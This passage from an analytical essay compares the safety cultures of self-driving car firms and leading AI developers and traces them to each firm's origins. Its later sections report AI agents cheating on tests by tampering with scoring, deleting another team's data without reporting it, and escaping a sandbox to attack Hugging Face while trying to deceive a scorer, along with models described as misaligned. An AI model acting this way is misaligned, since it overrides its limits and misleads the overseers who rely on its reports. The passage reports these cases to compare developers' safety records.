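Uber also created a safety department separate from the engineers who developed and tested the cars, and hired experienced safety managers, one of them from aviation, to run it. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

Uber also told outsiders more about its safety practices, publishing a voluntary safety assessment in November 2018. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported a fuller version. According to Claims Journal (2020), Uber also promised to set up an independent advisory board and to release the framework it used to argue that its cars were safe, so that others could criticize it. Uber had an obvious motive for this openness, because it needed officials and the public to let its cars back on the road.

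Uber's crash had discredited its old ways, and newcomers had taken senior posts, as happened in nuclear power after Three Mile Island. But most of the people at the top stayed, including Eric Meyhofer, who continued to run the self-driving unit. Some of the ten current and former employees interviewed by Business Insider doubted that the new rules had fixed the underlying problems, although a leaked survey showed that staff felt good about the safety of the cars. Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish building its safety management system, but it sold the unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

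### Academics or consumer technologists?

Uber's self-driving unit can be traced to either a university or a consumer technology company. Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) reports that Uber hired four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The NTSB was told that the unit started with 40 employees, so nearly all of its first staff probably came from the university. Meyhofer had worked at the same centre. But the group was building a product for a consumer technology company, alongside software engineers in San Francisco. Those engineers complained to Business Insider that the Pittsburgh staff were academics who had never built a real product.

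Anyone who picks an origin after the crash, as people do with Boeing, can make a case for either one. Uber's unit had no safety manager, much like a university laboratory where nobody has the power to check the work, such as those at Texas Tech. It also tested immature software on public roads, much as websites release early and fix problems later. Neither origin fits fully, though. Consumer technology companies usually watch their systems closely, but Uber hardly looked at its recordings. Academics usually share their research, and Carnegie Mellon University (2015) had announced that it would work with Uber on subjects including vehicle safety, but a year later the two had not begun any joint projects, according to Reuters.

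### Cruise and the San Francisco accident

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car pulled over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

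Cruise (2024) published a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and GM had hired, on what Cruise told officials after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. An engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew of it before that day's meetings with regulators and city officials.

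In those meetings Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. They did not mention the dragging themselves, because they assumed that officials would notice it and ask. In three meetings, bad internet connections probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that ended before its own car hit the woman. Its leaders, one of whom wrote that "we are under siege", were preoccupied with correcting the first news stories, which had wrongly blamed Cruise for the whole accident.

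California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned along with other senior managers, according to Michigan Public (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a failure to understand what a regulated company owes the public. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead officials. But Cruise and GM were paying the firm, which did not interview the regulators. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

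The law firm did not examine the safety of Cruise's cars or how Cruise managed it, so its report is good evidence about Cruise's disclosure norm but weak evidence about its safety culture. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before they injured a pedestrian.

The habits of software companies might explain Cruise's silence. Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, argued that the conduct it condemned is normal in technology companies, most of which would probably have been less open. But Vogt, who came from the technology industry, was still chief executive and personally decided what journalists could see, so we can't tell whether the silence came from Cruise's origins or from him. A background in car-making would not have guaranteed candour, since GM paid $900 million in 2015 after hiding a deadly ignition fault from NHTSA.

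GM owned about 79 percent of Cruise but largely left it alone until the accident. GM then took close control, as Fortune (2024) reported, and Cruise appointed a new chief safety officer. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and the growing competition.

### Waymo

Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026. In its published crash analyses, which cover well over 100 million driverless miles, its cars had roughly 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

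The analyses are Waymo's own, but outsiders can check part of them because federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. The human crash rate is less certain because drivers don't report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate the rest. The analyses find that Waymo's cars have about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If the estimate for humans were double the true figure, Waymo's cars would still have about 60 percent fewer, and the estimate would have to be about five times the true figure for the advantage to disappear. An earlier study using claims data from the insurer Swiss Re also favoured Waymo, but some of its authors worked for the company.

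The data can't yet show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so at that rate only a few people would have died over the distance Waymo has analysed.

Injury counts also miss dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, which went further than California's order but came after it. This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year, and the company has issued several software recalls since 2024.

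Waymo publishes far more about its crashes than Uber or Cruise did, but it also has better results to publish. However, in 2022 it won a court order that let it withhold details of its safety procedures from public records as trade secrets.

Some of Waymo's caution dates from around 2013, when Google let employees try a car that drove itself on freeways but needed a person to watch it. Cameras recorded them napping and putting on make-up, and Google gave up on cars that relied on a person to take over. Waymo's chief executive told reporters about this in October 2017, at about the time Uber was removing the second operator from its test cars.

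### How far origins explain the differences

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start to public driverless rides | Under 4 years (planned) | 9 years | 11 years |
| Safety practice | One poorly supervised operator, then much stricter rules after the crash | Little independent evidence | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but repeated trouble on freeways |
| Disclosure | Little until after the crash | Left out the worst fact | Detailed crash data, some procedures secret |
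| Risk appetite | Removed safeguards in order to run more cars | Planned service in more than a dozen cities | Paused freeway rides nationally after incidents without injuries |

The founders' professions don't explain the gap between Uber and Waymo. Each project began with university roboticists inside a Californian consumer technology company. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer, helped start Google's project and later led Uber's. Uber removed him in 2017 amid accusations that he had taken Google's designs.

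Time in the field fits the record better. In early 2018 Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions by its human drivers, according to Business Insider. Waymo had reported an average of about 5,600 miles between interventions in California, according to Autofile (2018). The NTSB warned against reading too much into such figures, because a cautious developer may make its drivers take over more often, but a gap of about 400 times is hard to explain that way. However, a company that accepts less risk also takes longer to launch, so Waymo's eleven years may partly reflect its caution.

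Uber was also under more pressure. It was losing a lot of money, and many observers thought its future depended on replacing its paid drivers, as Fortune (2018) reported. The self-driving unit was spending about $600 million a year, and its leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, would close it. They planned an impressive demonstration ride. Business Insider found that in November 2017 a product manager asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later engineers turned off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. Their email gave safety as the reason, since a sudden stop could surprise other drivers, but a smoother ride also suited the demonstration. Some staff could earn large bonuses for meeting deadlines.

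Google made plenty of money from advertising and did not need its cars to succeed by any particular date. Cruise's position was more mixed, because it had a rich owner but was also expanding fast. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes the company's plans for more than a dozen cities.

Uber's history may have mattered more than its engineers' professions. It had built its ride-hailing business by entering cities without taxi licences and arguing with officials afterwards, and it did much the same with self-driving cars in San Francisco. Travis Kalanick ran Uber both times, so the pattern could have reflected his personal style. He had left by the time Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, which suggests that the appetite for risk outlasted him. But the unit's managers were then trying to impress his successor,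 and they might have built a different car for a more patient chief executive.

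## Where the leading AI developers came from and how they changed

DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all build large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and use computers. Like the self-driving car companies, they have different origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the others out of research laboratories and consumer technology companies.

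None of the six developers began in defence, so we can't tell from them whether starting there makes a developer more careful. Military work came later, and in July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

This section defines each developer's origin by who funded its early work and where its first staff came from, to avoid choosing an origin because it fits what happened later, as people do with Boeing.

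### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to predict markets, before starting DeepSeek in 2023. He had begun buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money elsewhere, according to an interview with Liang that ChinaTalk translated and annotated in *Deepseek*.

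The clearest habit DeepSeek took from the fund is its approach to hiring. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from around the time DeepSeek started, the fund credited its growth to choosing inexperienced people with potential and giving them room to innovate, and it expected the same approach to work in AI. This closely resembles the star model that some founders described in the Stanford study of young technology firms.

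DeepSeek has shared its methods openly, although former traders might be expected to keep theirs secret. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a paper on how DeepSeek trained R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

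Liang called open source "a cultural practice, rather than a business practice", according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. High-Flyer's money may also explain DeepSeek's openness. Traders keep their strategies secret because they depend on them for income, but DeepSeek did not depend on its models for income. ChinaTalk described it as the only one of China's seven main AI start-ups that had stuck to research and built no consumer products. If the money does explain DeepSeek's openness, a trading firm paid for it, which would be hard to predict from traders' usual secrecy.

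DeepSeek was much less open about safety. Its January 2025 paper on R1 reported no safety tests. The version published in *Nature* included them, and the journal reported that DeepSeek had added detail on safety in response to reviewers. Based on its own tests, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate compared with rivals', and better when a separate filter checked its answers. DeepSeek has also kept its training data private, as a trading firm might.

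DeepSeek publishes its discoveries but says little about dangers, as you would expect of academics. Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University, so the university may explain DeepSeek's disclosure norm better than the fund does. But an academic journal's rules also led DeepSeek to publish the safety results, and would have done so whatever the founder's background.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, who ran a programme that invests in start-ups, and researchers such as Ilya Sutskever from Google. They promised to encourage staff to publish their work, as universities do.

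In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some academics complained that withholding the model broke with scientific openness. OpenAI's early caution was already in conflict with its habit of publishing its work.

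In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of extra caution, from a time when it expected very powerful AI to arrive in a single leap. The company now preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing models gradually and learning from the problems that appear. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in 2024, objected that the release had itself been iterative deployment. Favero and colleagues warned that managers reinterpret a firm's past while competing over its future, and this looks like an example. Whoever is right, OpenAI had used staged release to justify holding a model back in 2019, and by 2025 it was using the practice to justify releasing models.

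The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned OpenAI into a consumer company. Four months later, OpenAI left the model's size and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

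### The arrival of staff from Meta

By October 2025 about 630 of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees, or about one in five, had worked at Meta, according to The Information's analysis of LinkedIn profiles. They held a smaller share of the top jobs than Navy veterans did at INPO, the nuclear industry's watchdog, where veterans held nearly all of them. But they included Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, and the heads of marketing and recruiting. The recruiting post is important if, as Schein thought, cultures last partly through whom a firm hires. However, the head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks.

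Some employees were uneasy, and a staff task force circulated a survey on whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's, according to an account in The Information quoted by Parekh (2025) in *AI*. Kevin Weil, a former Meta executive, had written a long memo in 2024 that set a goal of a billion weekly users. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among the executives who disliked its emphasis on numbers. She left that year, and according to The Decoder, the change of culture reportedly played a part. Altman called adverts a "last resort" in 2024, but by October 2025 he was praising the ones on Instagram. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026.

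It is doubtful that this was re-imprinting by hiring, because ChatGPT already had a huge audience before Weil or Simo arrived. OpenAI needed people who knew how to run a product of that size, and few companies other than Meta could supply them. The decision to become a consumer company may therefore explain both the hiring and the adverts. Simo also told staff that the aim was not to repeat what Meta had done.

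### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model built to work alone for long periods had failed in new ways during limited use by staff. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests.

In August OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. According to the newsletter thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not behave as OpenAI wanted. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also accepted that it needed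 to go beyond its published Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them.

A research model then gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also cancelled a launch of Astra after the model failed its safety tests, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company warned more than 100 institutions about agents (AI systems that act on their own) that had escaped its control.

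These decisions fit OpenAI's origin, because a careful research laboratory would pause and report its failures. They fit re-imprinting by accidents equally well, because most of them followed incidents that OpenAI's past caution had not prevented. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear and offshore oil operators had used safety cases for decades, so the practice came from outside both academia and consumer technology.

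David Robinson had argued for this kind of borrowing a month earlier. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, then resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Constantin, Robinson wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this was no longer safe. Robinson added that AI companies did not know how to run themselves like nuclear plants, with layers of backup, "but other people do". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it holds models back when it needs to slow down.

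Robinson is well placed to know, but is only one witness. The essay describes fixing problems after they appear, a habit that consumer technology companies rely on, and it came out in the same week as a cancelled launch. Both accounts may be true, since a company can stop for a serious failure and still move too fast between failures.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff fits its academic origin less well. In October it confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes them as safety researchers and quotes OpenAI's statement that they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that such researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but thought the company had to explain what kind of information justified the dismissals.

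Some of OpenAI's publications also reflect legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework for cases where its own practices go further than the law requires.

### Google DeepMind

Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met as researchers at University College London. The company started in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind announced its main results, including AlphaGo, in scientific journals. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. Another program, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins, and by 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million of its predictions for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

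In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI lab. Like DeepMind, Google Brain had published its research freely. In 2017 Google researchers, several of them at Brain, described the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals later used. A clash between academics and product engineers therefore can't easily explain what followed the merger.

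The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, DeepMind withheld the code, then released it for academic use six months later after scientists protested. In March 2025, DeepMind released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model, and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later.

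Hassabis ran DeepMind before and after these changes, so a new leader can't be the reason. Dasgupta and David's contrast between working for credit and working for income fits better, because ChatGPT's success made income matter much more. DeepMind's researchers still publish a great deal, including safety work, but they have more to lose when a paper helps a competitor.

### Anthropic

Seven people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had earlier worked at Google Brain, according to The Singju Post (2025). Ahn and Greve found that founders bring with them parts of the culture of the organization they came from, but Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Like Carl Zeiss, who disliked how other lens makers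 worked, they may have built their company partly in reaction to their earlier experience.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first frontier safety framework from a leading developer, best reflects this. It sorted models by level of danger, an idea taken from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and committed Anthropic to pause training if its precautions fell behind. OpenAI published a framework three months later, and Google did so the following May. DiMaggio and Powell would expect this kind of imitation in a new field. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

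In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping its promise to pause training unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones might simply set the pace. It would instead publish safety goals and regular risk reports. Competition had thus changed the company's most distinctive founding commitment. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* described a similar problem in 2024, when many people thought Anthropic had the strongest public model even though it had often said it did not want to add to an arms race.

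Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work such as alignment.

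Anthropic's training delay is good evidence about its safety culture, because the company acted when its own rules no longer promised a pause. It is weaker evidence about the influence of its origins, because Amodei was both a founder and the chief executive, and the whole industry was under pressure to slow down after the year's incidents, including OpenAI's. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

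Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, saw little difference between them. Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon criticized the safety work as inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also complained that researchers who saw the danger kept working because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

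Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Few executives speak so frankly about their own company's product. By Hubinger's estimate, though, Anthropic is knowingly accepting a very large risk, because its leaders think the alternative is worse. Its founders' worry about AI seems to have influenced what the company admits more than whether it takes part in the race.

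### Meta

Meta is a consumer technology company, but the AI laboratory it set up in 2013 also had an academic origin. Its first head, Yann LeCun, remained a professor at New York University. The laboratory published its research and gave away tools such as PyTorch, which many AI researchers now use.

Meta often followed the consumer technology habit of releasing products early and reversing quickly if something went wrong. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a model meant to help scientists, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model invented convincing nonsense. Meta could do that because the demonstration ran on its own computers. In February 2023 it shared the weights of another model, LLaMA, with approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copies, so a company cannot reverse their release.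 Meta nevertheless released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone that July.

Meta gave away these expensive models even though it guards the software behind its social networks. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them openly cost it little. Like DeepSeek, Meta could fund its research from another business.

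In 2025 Zuckerberg started a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence and hired heavily from rivals. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI, and Gizmodo repeated a report that he tried to return before Meta announced his appointment. That summer Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. LeCun left Meta at the end of the year. The laboratory's first large model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

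In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after the reporters asked about them.

### xAI

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven others, many of them from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. In March 2025 it merged with X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business. SpaceX does a good deal of military work, but xAI was almost three years old when SpaceX bought it, so it did not begin as part of a defence contractor.

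Musk's stated beliefs alone would have misled a forecaster. He helped found OpenAI out of concern about AI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He registered xAI as a company the same month.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, and published one in August. It had also issued a draft safety framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the company publicly. The day before the Grok 4 launch, after xAI changed its instructions, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI apologized, explained the fault and removed the code responsible, which had been live for 16 hours. In January 2026 users got Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children, and several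 governments opened investigations.

These are the errors one would expect from people who release early and correct later. The speed could equally come from Musk, who also ran SpaceX and Tesla in a hurry, or from the need to catch up with rivals that started years earlier. xAI has been open in some respects, publishing the weights of its first model in 2024 and posting the instructions it gives Grok.

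### Growth, hiring and product revenue

| Developer | Origin | Early practice that reflects it | Later conduct that fits | Later conduct that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | Hired inexperienced people with potential | Kept its training data private | Published weights and methods |
| OpenAI | Non-profit research laboratory | Published its research | Disclosed failures and paused training in 2026 | Kept GPT-4's design secret; turned to adverts |
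| Google DeepMind | University researchers | Announced results in journals | Gave away protein predictions | Held back papers on generative AI |
| Anthropic | OpenAI staff worried about safety | First scaling policy | Delayed training in November 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause alone |
| Meta | Social network with an academic laboratory | Released research tools; withdrew a faulty demonstration quickly | Released Llama models widely | Kept Muse Spark closed |
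| xAI | Musk's companies and staff from rival laboratories | Launched quickly | Published safety documents late | Published its first model's weights despite competing for customers |

The academic habit of publishing weakened at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta after language models became important products. Growth probably contributed. OpenAI went from about 500 people to more than 3,000 in two years, according to Parekh, so even if nobody had left, about five in six of its staff would have been new. That many newcomers can't learn a laboratory's habits mainly by watching its founders, which is how Schein thought most newcomers learn.

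Interconnects argued that the large laboratories were coming to resemble big technology companies because they had to pay for the next generation of models, "not because the culture has changed". It said those models would cost around $100 billion, which a developer that was not already rich could raise only by looking normal to investors. DeepSeek's case supports this argument, since it did not need investors and stayed open. Meta's case fits less well. It had as much advertising money in 2026 as when it gave its models away, but it changed course after reorganizing its laboratory and hiring new leaders.

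People also move between the six developers. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and then to a start-up Murati had founded, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Coxon and Zhao moved between developers, and most of xAI's founders came from its rivals. These moves spread habits across the industry and make the companies less independent of one another than their separate histories suggest.

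It is too early to call any of these changes re-imprinting. Marquis and Tilcsik's definition requires a habit to outlast the conditions that produced it, and competition for customers and investors has not eased. If OpenAI kept working like a consumer company after it no longer needed to grow, that would be an imprint, but for now it may only be responding to its market. The influence of the developers' older origins is just as hard to test, because founders still run all six and nobody has yet seen how one of these companies behaves under someone else.

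## Do origins predict AI developers' safety records?

The histories of the leading AI developers aren't enough to determine how much of their conduct comes from their origins. But outsiders have scored the developers on their safety promises, their disclosures and their models' behavior. If origins matter, companies with similar origins should get similar scores. So far, whether they do depends on which companies and models are compared, and a company's country or age fits the scores better than its origins do.

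### What the companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), which adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on any subject it left out, and saying that the company "may" do something earned less than saying that it will.

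Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped to write its framework, came third. The median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because a young industry was judged by the standards of much older ones. Still, a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Two of the criteria come close to safety culture. The first, risk culture, covers things like safety drills and staff training. Nvidia, the chip maker, scored highest with 75 percent, for promising regular drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or lower. The second is how clearly a company's leaders commit to managing risk. xAI and Anthropic both scored 50 percent, while Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. The assessors found little on this in Google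 DeepMind's framework except a remark that it complements Google's existing practices. Google may describe those practices elsewhere, but the assessors read only the frameworks.

xAI earned its 50 percent with sentences such as one that it "seriously considers safety and security" when developing AI. It had also promised to share its test results, and then released Grok 4 without them. Stelling and colleagues give this as an example of why their scores may not match conduct. A careful company that writes little down would score badly too.

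The frameworks reveal least about developers' risk appetite. Campos and colleagues wanted each developer to state how much harm it would accept and how likely that harm could be. US aviation rules, for example, require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No AI developer gives such a figure. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Two companies could therefore publish the same definition of severe harm and take very different risks.

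### What they disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project that began at Stanford University, scores companies on how much they publish about their models, including the data, labour and computing power behind them. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers used public information to score ten companies on 100 indicators, then let the companies dispute the results. For the second, in May 2024, 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, which included some information they had not published before. A company's score therefore depends partly on its willingness to submit a report.

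The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI shared last place with 14. Yet in the framework assessment, xAI had been among the four highest scorers on promises to tell the public about risks. IBM began about a century ago by selling machines to businesses, so it came from none of the four settings of trading, academia, consumer technology and defence. It may have scored higher because its business customers expect more documentation than Grok's users do.

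The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of each company's conduct. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. A panel of six academics and the founder of a campaign group graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a voluntary survey of the companies. The panel considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses later that year. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

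| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | D− | 0.47 |

The two overall rankings are similar but not independent, because the Institute's panel graded the frameworks as one of its six areas. The panel also knew which company it was grading, so a good reputation may have raised a company's marks in several areas.

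DeepSeek got a D− for information sharing even though it publishes its models' weights and methods. The panel was probably looking mostly for safety information, which DeepSeek seldom publishes. An index that gave more credit for open weights would put DeepSeek higher and Anthropic lower.

### How often their models cheat

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report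 it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The uncertainty is large. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so chance could explain much of the gap between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's best model, but not the gap between those three and Grok.

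Developers with good documents did not always have well-behaved models. Nvidia had the highest score for risk culture, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists its open model among the worst cheaters. Developers' rankings also depend on the test. When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, Google's newest models were among the hardest to fool.

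OpenAI's low rate is especially hard to trace to its founding. By Faisal's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment during a security test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's newest model may cheat less because of what the company learned from that incident.

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. A government measure would be a useful check. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for forbidden steps in each model's reasoning and actions. The figures are minimums because the monitor misses some cheating.

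### Sorting the models by origin

Of the four companies with cheating rates above, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic began mainly as research organizations. xAI grew out of Elon Musk's companies and is closest to consumer technology. If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google, the three research companies average (0.8 + 4.1 + 8.0) / 3 = 4.3 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI. A research origin seems to make a very large difference.

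But OpenAI could also count as a consumer technology company, since Sam Altman came from start-ups and ChatGPT is a consumer product. Gemini 3.8 Flash could equally represent Google. The table gives the average cheating rates for each combination, to the nearest percentage point.

| Google's model | OpenAI counts as research | OpenAI counts as consumer technology |
|---|---|---|
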